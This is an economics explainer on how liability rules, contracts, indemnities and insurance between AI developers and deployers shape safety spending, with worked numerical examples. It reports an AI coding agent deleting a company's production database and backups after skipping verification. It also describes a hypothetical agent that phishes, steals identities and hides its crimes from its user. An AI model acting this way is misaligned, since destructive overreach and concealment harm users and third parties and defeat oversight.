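# How dividing liability between AI developers and deployers affects spending on safety

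## Two firms that can each prevent the same harm

Most AI products pass through at least two firms before they reach the public. A developer trains a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, and supplies it to others. A deployer either builds a product on the model (an integrator) or uses the model in its own work (an operator). Both firms can spend money to make harm less likely, and AI liability law determines which of them pays if the system causes harm anyway. The law therefore also affects spending on safety, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has much more reason to prevent them than one that doesn't.

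Economists worked out the basic theory decades ago, with drivers, cyclists and restaurant kitchens in mind. The theory has only recently been applied to AI, and the law is unsettled. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers AI agents that go rogue. A few days earlier, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was being sued over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, into national law.

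### From the model to the person harmed

The supply chain behind an AI product is long. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links between about 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents such as news articles and press releases. It defines an organisation as upstream of another if the first supplies something that materially enables the second's AI work. Chip makers and data annotators are far up the chain, end users are at the bottom, and model developers are somewhere in between. A company can hold several places at once. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs its own chatbot. A company that is both developer and deployer bears both shares of the liability however the law divides it, so the division matters only when the two are separate firms.

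In April 2026, programmers at PocketOS, which sells booking software to car-rental companies, were using Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent misread a routine task and deleted PocketOS's whole production database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

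Anthropic was the developer. Cursor and PocketOS were both deployers, Cursor as an integrator and PocketOS as an operator. PocketOS's customers were the rental companies. TechRound reported that people came to collect cars and staff could not match them with a booking. Those drivers were third parties because they had bought nothing from Anthropic, Cursor or PocketOS. The lasting damage was small because PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data.

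Different firms could have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, or limited the damage, with fairly ordinary measures. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the model afterwards produced an explanation in which it had guessed, skipped verification and run a destructive command nobody had requested. More training by the model's developer might have made that behaviour rarer. PocketOS could have kept the agent in a test environment, but the agent had production-level access to Railway's systems. The most recent surviving backup was three months old. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports a complaint by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, that Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation.

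### What each firm can do

Economists use the word care for anything a firm spends to make harm less likely. For a developer, care begins with alignment training, or training a model to behave as its makers and users intend. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model; adversarial training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour; and fine-tuning on examples of good answers (Tsoy, 2026, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*). Developers can also evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards against misuse (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) adds changes to a system's basic architecture, research into how models work inside, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults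 before release.

A deployer can test the finished product on the tasks its customers will set, restrict which files and tools the system can reach, monitor its behaviour in use, and have a person check important outputs. It can also train the model further on its own data. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot starts giving unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. The agency has records of real customer questions and the developer does not, so Tsoy models the agency's data as more effective per data point than the developer's. However, the developer's training improves every product built on the model, while the agency's training improves only its own chatbot.

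Neither firm can fully substitute for the other in preventing harm. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) considers an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One firm trains the base model, and a second adapts it with data from two hospitals. Nobody can easily tell from the finished model which firm's contribution caused a fault, and the second firm may be unable to reverse a bad choice by the first. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that user-facing firms often know little about what happened upstream. The developer, in turn, does not control how its customers deploy the model.

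Some harms are almost entirely within one firm's control. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks, so the user, even with reasonable care, could not prevent or even detect the crime. Only the developer could have done much about it. Other harms depend mainly on the operator. For example, alignment training cannot restore data that the operator never backed up. In most of the interesting cases, both firms can reduce the same risk.

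### The legal rules

Weil stresses that third parties cannot punish firms for an unsafe product by leaving, as customers can, because they were never customers. The firms therefore keep the benefits of the product while third parties suffer part of the harm. Liability is one way to make the firms pay for that harm.

The law has two basic rules for when a firm must pay for harm it causes. Under strict liability, the firm must pay whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it must pay only if it took less care than the law required. According to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), negligence is the dominant rule in American accident law, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that American developers already face negligence claims. They think that strict liability is conceivable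 for the most capable models, but that courts are usually reluctant to add to the list of especially dangerous activities.

Other rules apply when two firms are liable for the same harm. Suppose a third party loses €100,000 and a court finds both the developer and the deployer liable. Under joint and several liability, the victim can make either firm pay the whole sum. The firm that paid may then have recourse, a claim against the other firm for a share, which American lawyers call contribution. Under residual liability, one firm pays only what another liable party cannot. If the deployer must pay first and has only €30,000, it pays that and the developer pays the remaining €70,000. A firm with too few assets to cover the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, and raising a judgment beyond what it can pay gives it no more reason to take care. A manufacturer may also be able to use the development-risk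 defence, which frees it from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

### The accident model

Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) gave the first formal proofs of how liability rules affect care. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) extended the analysis to how much of a risky activity people undertake, and his *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) synthesized the field. These works usually model an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a cyclist, who can both act to avoid a collision. The AI case needs a slightly different model, with two injurers and a third-party victim whose own behaviour doesn't affect the risk. Golding's *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (1982) set out that version, building on Landes and Posner's *Joint and Multiple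 Tortfeasors* (1980).

Write x for the developer's spending on care and y for the deployer's. The chance of harm, p(x,y), depends on both. H is the size of the harm. Society wants to keep the total of prevention costs and expected harm as low as possible, so it wants to minimise

x + y + p(x,y)H

Minimizing the total of safety spending and expected harm usually leaves some harm in place. In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002), a first step of care costs 3 and cuts expected harm from 15 to 10. A second step costs another 3 but cuts expected harm only to 8. The second step makes accidents rarer, but it costs more than the harm it prevents.

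The model assumes that more care by either firm lowers the chance of harm, with each extra euro achieving less than the one before. It also assumes that firms treat a 10% chance of paying €100,000 as equal to a certain cost of €10,000. If some care by each firm is worthwhile, the best levels of x and y then satisfy two conditions at once:

−(∂p/∂x)H = 1 and −(∂p/∂y)H = 1

∂p/∂x is the change in the chance of harm when the developer spends one more euro, and it is negative because care lowers that chance. Reversing its sign and multiplying by H gives the expected harm that the extra euro prevents. To meet the first condition, the developer must therefore keep spending until its last euro prevents exactly one euro of expected harm. The deployer must do the same to meet the second.

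If the law makes a developer pay for all the harm, the developer will minimise its own costs, x + p(x,y)H. This sum omits the deployer's spending, y, but the developer does not choose y, so its best choice of x still satisfies the first condition. A developer that pays for none of the harm minimises x alone, so it chooses x = 0, because each euro of care costs it a euro and saves it nothing. This is true however little the care costs and however well it works, so a €10 test that would prevent €10,000 of expected harm is still a €10 loss to the developer. A deployer that pays for none of the harm likewise chooses y = 0. Shavell (2005) finds that victims also choose zero care when they know that they will receive full compensation.

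Real firms also have other reasons to take care, such as reputation, regulation and the wish to keep customers. The model omits these to isolate the effect of liability. It is most realistic for harm to third parties, where pressure from customers is weakest.

### A worked example

Suppose that harm costs a third party 100, with all amounts in thousands of euros per deployment. If neither firm takes care, the chance of harm is 20%. Each firm can take one measure that halves the chance, at a cost of 4 for the developer and 2 for the deployer. (Alignment training is mostly a cost that a developer pays once, so the 4 is best read as one deployment's share of it.) The figures are invented, but their pattern is close to that of a table for injurers and victims in Shavell (2002).

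| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Developer only | 4 | 10% | 10 | 14 |
| Deployer only | 2 | 10% | 10 | 12 |
| Both firms | 6 | 5% | 5 | 11 |

The best outcome is for both firms to take care, at a total cost of 11. If the deployer is already careful, the developer's measure costs 4 and reduces expected harm by 5, a net gain of 1. If the developer is already careful, the deployer's measure costs 2 and also reduces expected harm by 5, a net gain of 3. These comparisons are a cruder form of the two marginal conditions, since each firm can take only one step of care instead of many small ones.

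### The least-cost avoider

A popular legal short cut for such cases is to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) traces the idea to work published in 1972 and lists several American cases that use it. The short cut works well where one party's care is enough. If two barges are about to collide and either can steer away, only the one that can do so at less cost should turn. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the two parties' efforts perfect substitutes, meaning that once one party acts, the other should do nothing.

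In the worked example, the deployer's measure costs 2 and the developer's costs 4. The deployer's measure only halves the risk, leaving a 10% chance of harm. If it removed the risk entirely, the deployer should act alone and the developer's spending would be wasted. As it is, the developer can cut the remaining risk to 5% for less than the reduction is worth. Relying only on the deployer because it is cheaper gives a total cost of 12, which is better than relying only on the developer but worse than having both act. Shavell (2002) makes the same objection in general terms, warning that the idea of choosing the cheaper party "may be misleading" for accidents that both sides should help prevent.

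AI adds a difficulty because the firm that can prevent the harm most cheaply varies with the hazard. It is the developer for Weil's phishing agent, but probably the operator for an agent with needless access to a live database. A court that always held the developer liable, or always the operator, would be wrong in many cases.

### What the rules do to the total

A negligence rule that requires both measures can in theory reach a total cost of 11. If the deployer complies and the developer doesn't, only the developer is negligent. It then faces expected damages of 10 (a 10% chance of paying 100), so it will spend 4 to avoid them. The deployer will likewise spend 2 to avoid 10. Both take care, neither is liable, and the third party bears the remaining expected harm of 5. Golding proves more generally that both firms take the right level of care if courts know what that level is for each firm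 and can see what each firm did.

That demands a lot of a court, which must understand both firms because the right level of care for one depends on what the other can do and at what cost. Courts also can't observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver glances in the mirror, which is Shavell's example. Much of a developer's safety work is presumably at least as hard to reconstruct years later. Weil expects courts to ask whether the company used well-established alignment techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system given what anyone knew about making it safe.

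Under a negligence rule, the price of an activity also leaves out part of its cost. In Shavell (1980), careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they still sometimes hit, so fares are too low and there are too many taxi rides. In the worked example, two careful firms spend 6 on care per deployment, but the total cost to society is 11. A deployment that brings in 8 before the cost of care will therefore go ahead, even though it costs society more than it brings in.

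Under strict liability, a court does not have to judge how careful anyone was, but the law must still specify who pays. Suppose it makes one firm pay, and the two firms cannot bargain over care.

If only the developer is liable, it takes care, because its expected cost is 14 with care (4 for the measure and 10 in expected damages) and 20 without. The deployer pays no damages, so it takes no care. The total expected cost is 14.

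If only the deployer is liable, it takes care, because its expected cost is 12 (2 plus 10) with care and 20 without. The developer does nothing, so the total cost is also 12.

Both rules improve on the 20 that results when nobody is liable, but neither reaches 11. With these numbers, making the deployer pay is better, but only because the deployer's measure costs less. If the two prices were swapped, the ranking would reverse.

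The calculation's weak assumption is that the two firms cannot bargain, since a developer and a deployer usually have a contract already. If only the deployer is liable, the developer's missing measure would cost the developer 4 and save the deployer 5 in expected damages. If only the developer is liable, the deployer's missing measure would cost the deployer 2 and save the developer 5. In each case, the liable firm has good reason to offer to pay the other to take the measure.

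## When contracts undo the legal allocation

If the developer and the deployer in the worked example can bargain over care, they reach the best total, 11, whichever one the law makes liable. A liable deployer will buy the developer's measure at any price between 4 and 5, and both firms gain. A liable developer could offer a discount of 3 to any deployer that commits to taking the deployer's measure. That discount is more than the measure costs the deployer and less than it saves the developer.

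Economists call this result the Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase. It requires one of the two firms to be liable. If the third party bears the harm, neither firm owes damages that bargaining could reduce, so the total stays at 20.

The fee for the model determines which firm ultimately bears the cost of damages. Suppose both firms have agreed to take care, so expected damages are 5 per deployment. The deployer is liable, and the developer charges it 20 per deployment. If a new law makes the developer liable instead and the fee rises by 5, both firms are as well off as before.

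| | Deployer liable, fee of 20 | Developer liable, fee of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's cost (fee + care + damages) | 20 + 2 + 5 = 27 | 25 + 2 + 0 = 27 |
| Developer's income (fee − care − damages) | 20 − 4 − 0 = 16 | 25 − 4 − 5 = 16 |

### A liable buyer who demands safety

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, proved a version of this for products that injure bystanders, such as a lawnmower that flings a stone into a neighbour's eye. The manufacturer corresponds to the AI developer and the consumer to the deployer. In their model, many manufacturers compete on price and safety, and consumers can see how safe each product is. Consumers choose a product, then decide how much of it to buy and how carefully to use it.

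Hay and Spier's first proposition is that if buyers must pay for all the harm, and have the money to do so, the market reaches the best possible outcome. Manufacturers build in the right amount of safety even though they are not liable for any of the harm.

Competition pushes the price of a product down to its production cost, which in the model is just the manufacturer's spending on safety, x. A buyer who spends y on care and pays for all harm therefore has a total cost per unit of x + y + p(x,y)H, the same sum that society wants to minimise. A manufacturer that offers too little or too much safety loses its customers to a rival whose product costs them less overall. The surviving product therefore satisfies the developer's condition for the best level of care, −(∂p/∂x)H = 1.

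Deployers that are liable also buy the right quantity. Under a negligence rule, the deployer went ahead with a project that brought in 8, before subtracting the cost of care, even though the project cost society 11. A liable deployer would have to pay the full 11, so it would drop the project.

The model is not symmetrical, however. If only the manufacturer were liable, the price would rise to cover its expected damages, but buyers would take no care, because they would already have paid for the product and further care would cost them money and save them nothing. Buyers purchase the manufacturer's care as part of the product, but their own care comes after the sale, and sellers in the model offer only a price and a level of safety. To get care from a deployer, a liable developer needs a contract that requires it and a way to enforce that contract.

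Hay and Spier note that manufacturers typically can't control how people use their products after the sale. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers has more control. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a business customer that breaks its usage policy. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up that power.

### Moving liability and adding liability

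Tsoy reaches a similar result for a market with one developer and several competing deployers. In the basic model, only the deployers bear the cost of accidents, through fines and lost reputation. The developer chooses how much safety training to do and then negotiates an access fee with each deployer. In an appendix, the developer is liable too. Because it then wants deployers to take some care, it negotiates with each one over both the fee and the deployer's safety spending.

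A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/N^β

N is the effective amount of safety training from both firms, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The b term is the cost that more training can reduce. The a term is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including ordinary production costs.

Suppose the law shifts part of the accident cost from the deployers to the developer. The developer adds its expected damages to the fee, and the two sides face the same bargaining problem as before. The fee rises, but everyone's safety spending and profits stay the same.

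New liability is different, because it charges the firms for harm that neither of them paid for before. If the developer's new cost per unit is a′ + b′/N^β, safety investment rises or falls with the product

(1 − a − a′ − w)(b + b′)

New liability raises b + b′, so each extra round of training saves more money. But it also lowers the profit margin, 1 − a − a′ − w, where 1 is the most any customer would pay for a unit and w is the cost of running the model. In Tsoy's account, this margin limits what the firms can invest in safety.

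If a new rule raises the avoidable cost by 20% and lowers the margin by 5%, the product of the two rises by 14% (1.2 × 0.95), so the firms invest more. If the margin falls by the same amount but the avoidable cost rises by only 2%, the product falls by 3% and the firms invest less. In this model, new liability therefore reduces investment only when it falls almost entirely on accidents that training can't prevent. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies to everyday failures such as bad advice.

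Even when the choice of liable firm makes no difference, safety spending can be too low. In Tsoy's model, the developer pays for its training before it negotiates fees, so it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit. Suppose the deployers also do some training, the fee is a subscription, and the two sides split the gains equally. If the parameter for how well the developer's data transfers to the deployers' tasks is one half, the developer collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The deployers would gain as a group by paying for more data, but they negotiate separately. Moving liability from one firm to the other doesn't solve this problem.

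### Where the bargain fails

The next table uses the worked example with a liable deployer, and each row breaks one of the conditions for a successful bargain. The developer's measure costs 4 and would normally be worth 5 to the deployer. In every row it is worth less than 4 to the deployer, so the deployer doesn't buy it and the total cost of care and harm stays at 12.

| Condition | What breaks it | Value of the developer's measure to the deployer |
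|---|---|---|
| Each firm can check the other's care | The deployer can't tell whether the developer took the measure | 0, since the developer could keep the money and do nothing |
| The liable firm can pay | The deployer has assets of only 30 | 1.5 |
| The liable firm knows the risk | The deployer thinks that harm is half as likely as it is | 2.5 |
| Bargaining is cheap | Negotiation costs the deployer 2 | 3 |

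Hay and Spier mention the third failure themselves, warning that buyer liability may work less well if buyers misjudge the risk. This seems a real danger with AI agents, which are new enough that many deployers have little experience of how often the agents fail.

Bargaining is also difficult because a developer usually pays for alignment training once and sells the resulting model to many customers. Suppose the training costs 400 and would save each of 100 deployers 5. It is worth 500 in total, but no deployer would pay for it alone, and even if each contributed the full 5, it would take 80 of them to cover the cost. Each would rather let the others pay, because the training improves the model for everyone.

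The developer can get around this by publishing a price. It does the training, adds 4 to every customer's fee, and relies on customers to prefer its model to a cheaper, less safe one. Safety reaches the market the same way in Hay and Spier's analysis. This works only if customers can tell which model is safer.

A published price does much less to make deployers careful. Unless the parties agree otherwise, Anthropic charges its business customers the rates on its public pricing page. If the law made Anthropic liable for more harm, it could raise those rates, but careful and careless customers would pay the same increase. In the worked example, a deployer paying the same price as everyone else would gain nothing by spending 2 on its own measure, so the total would stay at 14 even if the liable developer passed on all its expected damages. Tsoy's result avoids this problem because each developer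 and deployer also negotiate the deployer's safety spending.

### Caps and indemnities

The developers' standard contracts move liability between firms mainly through caps and indemnities. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover what the other party must pay outsiders. Neither takes away the rights of a victim who never signed the contract. Under the new European directive, no contract clause can defeat the victim's claim, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

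Anthropic supplies its services to businesses "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs are accurate. The customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose and when a person should review it. Each party's liability to the other is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap extends to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. The contract excludes liability for lost profits, lost business and lost data. Those exclusions would cover the main losses of a company that lost its production database, as PocketOS did.

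Suppose a deployer has paid Anthropic €10,000 in fees over the year and a court orders the deployer to pay a victim €100,000. Even with a good claim against Anthropic under the contract, the deployer could recover at most €10,000. Such a cap gives a developer little reason to take care. In the worked example, the developer's measure costs 4 and lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 5%. With a cap of 10, it would save the developer at most 0.5 in expected payments to the deployer.

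The cap also protects the customer, because it could limit what Anthropic recovered from a careless deployer if a court made Anthropic pay the victim. The exception is that the customer must cover, without a cap, third-party claims related to its inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. If courts read this exception narrowly, most of a large loss will stay with the firm the victim sued, but if they read it broadly, the customer could have to pay for nearly everything, since every output starts with an input.

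The agreement that OpenAI offered businesses in May 2025 shifted more liability to deployers. It had a similar 12-month cap, but customers also had to cover, without a cap, any third-party claim related to applications they had built on OpenAI's services. If a law made OpenAI liable for harm caused by a customer's application, the victim could collect from OpenAI, and OpenAI could then collect the same sum from the customer. The version dated 1 January 2026 still has the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

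In the worked example, a law that makes only the developer liable gives a total of 14 if the firms can't bargain over care. With this indemnity, the deployer expects to bear the damages, so it takes its own measure and the total falls to 12. It falls to 11 only if the deployer can also get the developer's measure, for instance by choosing a safer model. The contract doesn't secure that measure, because OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation but otherwise supplied them as is.

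The contracts are therefore good evidence that firms reallocate liability, but weak evidence that they bargain over how much care to take. Terms that leave most of the risk with the customer may be efficient, since deployers know their uses best and can choose between models. The same terms could also result from a few large suppliers dealing with customers who underestimate the risk. The terms alone don't show which explanation is right. It would be more useful to know whether deployers pay more for models that cause fewer accidents.

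### Copyright indemnities

Copyright is the main exception to this pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all promise to defend business customers against certain claims that AI outputs infringe intellectual property. Microsoft's promise is also an example of how a supplier can use an indemnity to get a deployer to take care.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and customers there keep the protection only if they meet the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. A customer's product must include a standing instruction telling the model to avoid copyright infringement. The customer must also test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep a report of the results. Products that generate open-ended text or code must also use filters that detect protected material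 and attempts to get around the model's restrictions.

A customer that wants Microsoft to defend it must show that it complied and hand over its test report, so Microsoft can enforce these conditions without inspecting every customer. The same arrangement would work in the earlier example. If a careful developer agrees to cover all damages on the condition that the deployer can prove it took its own measure, skipping the measure saves the deployer 2 but leaves it with a 10% chance of having to pay 100, so a solvent deployer will take the measure.

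Other suppliers attach similar conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), business customers lose the protection for outputs if they disable, ignore or fail to use relevant safety features. Google Cloud says its protection for generated output is based on the assumption that customers follow responsible AI practices.

Suppliers also avoid covering technology they don't control or haven't finished testing. SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, reports that customers who connect an outside model to Microsoft's Copilot Studio lose protection for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the conditions there. Google Cloud covers only the generally available versions of models such as Gemini on its Vertex AI platform. OpenAI excludes its beta services.

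Copyright probably gets this protection because the developer chooses the training data and customers can't inspect it. Customers also asked for help, and Microsoft presented its commitment as a response to their concerns about being sued. When Microsoft introduced the commitment for its Copilot products, it said the protection didn't cover claims unrelated to intellectual property.

However, a developer could use the same kind of contract for other harms. For example, it could offer to cover damage by a coding agent only if the operator kept recent backups and required a person to approve destructive commands. PocketOS, with its three-month-old backup, would probably have failed the first condition. An operator that knew it would lose its cover without recent backups would have a stronger reason to make them.

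### Who pays when an agent acts alone

The terms for AI agents put most of the responsibility on the user. OpenAI has had specific terms for Dots, its personal agents, since 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Under these terms, the user decides what access and authority to give an agent and is responsible for what it does, including transactions it carries out on the user's behalf. The user must also set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and monitor any accounts it can spend from.

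For ordinary mistakes, this gives the operator a useful incentive. A user who must pay for a wrong purchase has good reason to set a spending limit, which OpenAI can't choose as well without knowing the user's finances. The terms do less to prevent harms the user can't see. Weil's phishing agent hid its crimes from its user, so more supervision would have achieved little. The user's only real protection would have been to choose a better agent, and that requires knowing which agents are better.

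Banks are also declining to cover these losses. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, ActuIA reports. The new European directive won't help them much, because it covers injury, psychological harm and the destruction of non-professional data, but not lost money. A customer whose agent sends a payment to the wrong person may therefore be unable to get the money back from the developer or the bank.

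Hay and Spier would worry less about losses to users than about losses to bystanders. In a well-functioning market, people will pay more for a product that is less likely to hurt them, even if the manufacturer has no liability. But that argument depends on buyers judging the risk correctly. An individual is also much less likely than a large company to be able to pay for serious harm to somebody else.

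A supplier can also ban the riskiest uses. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its restrictions to cover AI agents, including a ban on using them for high-risk activities, according to ConductAtlas. A ban can prevent harm if the supplier enforces it, but otherwise it may mainly affect who pays. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, a customer that breaks the usage policy has to cover the resulting claims.

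### Insurance

Under liability insurance, the insurer pays the damages, but the developer and deployer still choose how much care to take. The premium determines whether insurance strengthens or weakens their incentive to take care.

Suppose the deployer is liable and buys full insurance from an insurer that can see what both firms do. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be 20 if neither firm took care, 10 if only the deployer did, and 5 if both did. The deployer saves 10 in premiums by spending 2 on its own measure. It would save another 5 if the developer also took its measure, so it is still willing to pay the developer 4 to do so. Insurance removes the deployer's risk of a sudden large loss without weakening either firm's reason to take care.

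Now suppose the insurer can't observe how much care each deployer takes and charges them all the same premium. The deployer's measure still costs 2 but no longer saves the deployer anything, so the deployer has no reason to pay for it or for the developer's measure. The chance of harm returns to 20%, and the insurer has to charge 20 to break even. The total cost is as high as it would be if nobody were liable, although the victim receives compensation.

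Insurers can reduce this problem by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, called a deductible. With a deductible of 50, the deployer's own measure saves the deployer 5 and is worth taking, but the developer's measure would save it only 2.5, less than the price of 4. The deployer would pay for both measures only if the deductible were at least 80, and the insurance would then cover at most a fifth of each loss.

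Hay and Spier conclude that requiring buyers to carry insurance could correct how much of a dangerous product people buy, but would not by itself make buyers more careful or products safer. It would do so only if premiums depended on care. An insurer may be better placed than a single deployer to arrange this. If it covers hundreds of businesses that use the same model, it can test the model once and adjust all their premiums, which would also give the developer a strong reason to improve it. But developers replace their models often, so an insurer may have little claims history for the current one.

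An insurer that can't price a risk may exclude it from the policy. A deployer with enough money to pay for the harm then bears the full cost again, so it has a strong reason to prevent it. A small integrator without cover has less reason to, because it can't pay out more than it owns. The same limit applies to its promise to indemnify the developer, so an exclusion in the integrator's policy can leave the developer paying for harm that their contract had assigned to the integrator.

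## When the deployer cannot see the developer's safety work

In the worked example, a liable deployer pays for the developer's safety measure only if it can tell that the developer took it. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because customers can't watch a model being trained. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) built an economic model of this problem in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. They find that a liable deployer checks the AI's work properly, but the developer then has no reason to make it more accurate. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the deployer often stops checking.

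### A professional with an AI adviser

The deployer in the model is an operator, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who uses AI to help make a decision. The operator chooses between a safe act and a risky one, such as prescribing an established drug or performing surgery. The safe act earns nothing and harms nobody. The risky act earns V, but with probability q the circumstances are bad and the act causes somebody else harm H, which is larger than V. The operator then also loses d, mainly through damage to its reputation, and no court can shift this loss to another firm.

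Before deciding, the operator can buy a recommendation from an AI model. In the paper's notation, p is the model's accuracy. With probability p, the recommendation rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise the model hallucinates, giving a confident answer that is based on false information and is no better than a coin toss. Everyone knows p₀, the baseline accuracy of existing technology. The developer can spend money to raise p above p₀, but the operator can't see whether it has done so.

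The operator can pay k to check a recommendation, for instance by looking up the cases that an AI-written legal brief cites. A check catches a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm. But it doesn't supply the right answer, so an operator that catches a hallucination knows no more about the right answer than it did before using the AI.

De Chiara and colleagues compare three rules:

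- Operator liability: the operator pays for the harm.
- Developer liability: the developer pays if the operator followed the AI's recommendation.
- Conditional liability: the developer pays if the operator checked the recommendation first, and the operator pays if it didn't.

The paper plots one case, in which V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. Raising accuracy by Δp costs 10[Δp(1 + p₀)]²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. The numbers below are calculated from the paper's formulas, mostly for a baseline accuracy of 0.5.

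Without advice, the risky act is a bad idea, because it earns 4 but carries a 30% chance of losing 24. A favourable recommendation from a model with accuracy 0.5 lowers that chance to 12.5%. If the operator then checks and finds nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 4%.

### Why a liable operator gets no extra accuracy

Excluding the price of the model, a liable operator expects to earn 1 if it follows a favourable recommendation without checking, and 1.87 if it checks first. Checking costs 0.2 and sometimes leads the operator to reject a recommendation that was right by luck, but it prevents most of the costly mistakes.

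The operator does best to check only when the AI's accuracy is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Below that range, it does best to ignore the AI and take the safe act. Above that range, the operator does best to follow a favourable recommendation without checking, because hallucinations are too rare to make checking worthwhile. These choices are also best for society because the operator bears the whole loss, H + d. This is the paper's Remark 1.

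The developer invests nothing (Remark 3). Suppose it promises to raise accuracy from 0.5 to 0.64, which would cost it 0.21. An operator that believed the promise would pay 0.42 more for the model. But once the operator has agreed to the price, the developer receives the same payment whether or not it does the work, so it would do better to skip the work. The operator can foresee this, so it pays only for an accuracy of 0.5.

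A high price wouldn't make the promise more believable. Buyers can sometimes infer quality from price when a better product costs more per unit to make, but in this model accuracy is a one-time expense.

### Why a liable developer can make harm more likely

If nobody checks, a hallucination causes harm when the circumstances are bad and the coin toss comes out favourable, which happens with probability q/2. A liable developer therefore keeps improving the model until the cost of the last improvement, per unit of accuracy, equals the damages it saves. Lemma 1 gives the two possible stopping points, where c′ is the cost of a little more accuracy:

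c′(Δp) = qH/2 if the operator doesn't check

c′(Δp) = (1 − m)qH/2 if it does

In the plotted case, the right-hand sides are 3 and 0.6. The operator doesn't check, so the developer spends 0.2 and raises accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.63.

Even this investment is below the ideal for a model that nobody checks. A unit of accuracy is worth 4.4 in total, partly because the operator can take more good opportunities, but it saves the developer only 3 in damages. The operator pays for the accuracy it expects, so the developer can't earn more by secretly providing a better model.

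The operator has stopped checking because it now risks only its reputation if it makes a mistake. At an accuracy of 0.63, it expects to earn 3.65 by following a favourable recommendation immediately, but 2.79 by checking first and obeying the result. The model is more accurate under developer liability, but the chance of harm is 5.5%, compared with 1.5% under operator liability.

De Chiara and colleagues compare the rules by joint profit, which is what the two firms together earn after fully compensating victims. Because joint profit includes the cost of harm, it also measures the benefit to society. At a baseline of 0.5, joint profit is 1.12 under operator liability and 0.99 under developer liability, but the ranking reverses at a baseline of about 0.65.

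| Baseline accuracy | Joint profit, operator liable | Joint profit, developer liable | Accuracy, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 0.89 |

Under Proposition 2, deployer liability can be better than developer liability only if it makes the deployer check and checking is worth the cost. Above some baseline level of safety, developer liability is always better, because the remaining errors are too rare for checking to matter much and only a liable developer will reduce them further.

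The best rule could therefore change as AI improves. But what matters is a model's accuracy on a particular task, and people may give better models harder and more dangerous tasks, so improvements in the models don't necessarily justify moving liability to developers. Developer liability could easily be better for routine uses of a model while operator liability is better for new uses of the same model.

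Developer liability is also better for low-risk tasks, which the paper defines as tasks worth doing even without advice. In the plotted case, these are tasks where the chance of bad circumstances is at most one in six. An operator that would go ahead anyway gains nothing by checking a favourable recommendation, so removing its liability doesn't lead it to skip any useful checks.

### Professionals with more to lose

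The operator's reputation strongly affects these results. When d = 4, an operator with no liability never checks (Remark 2). When d = 20, it has good reason to check even if the developer would pay the damages.

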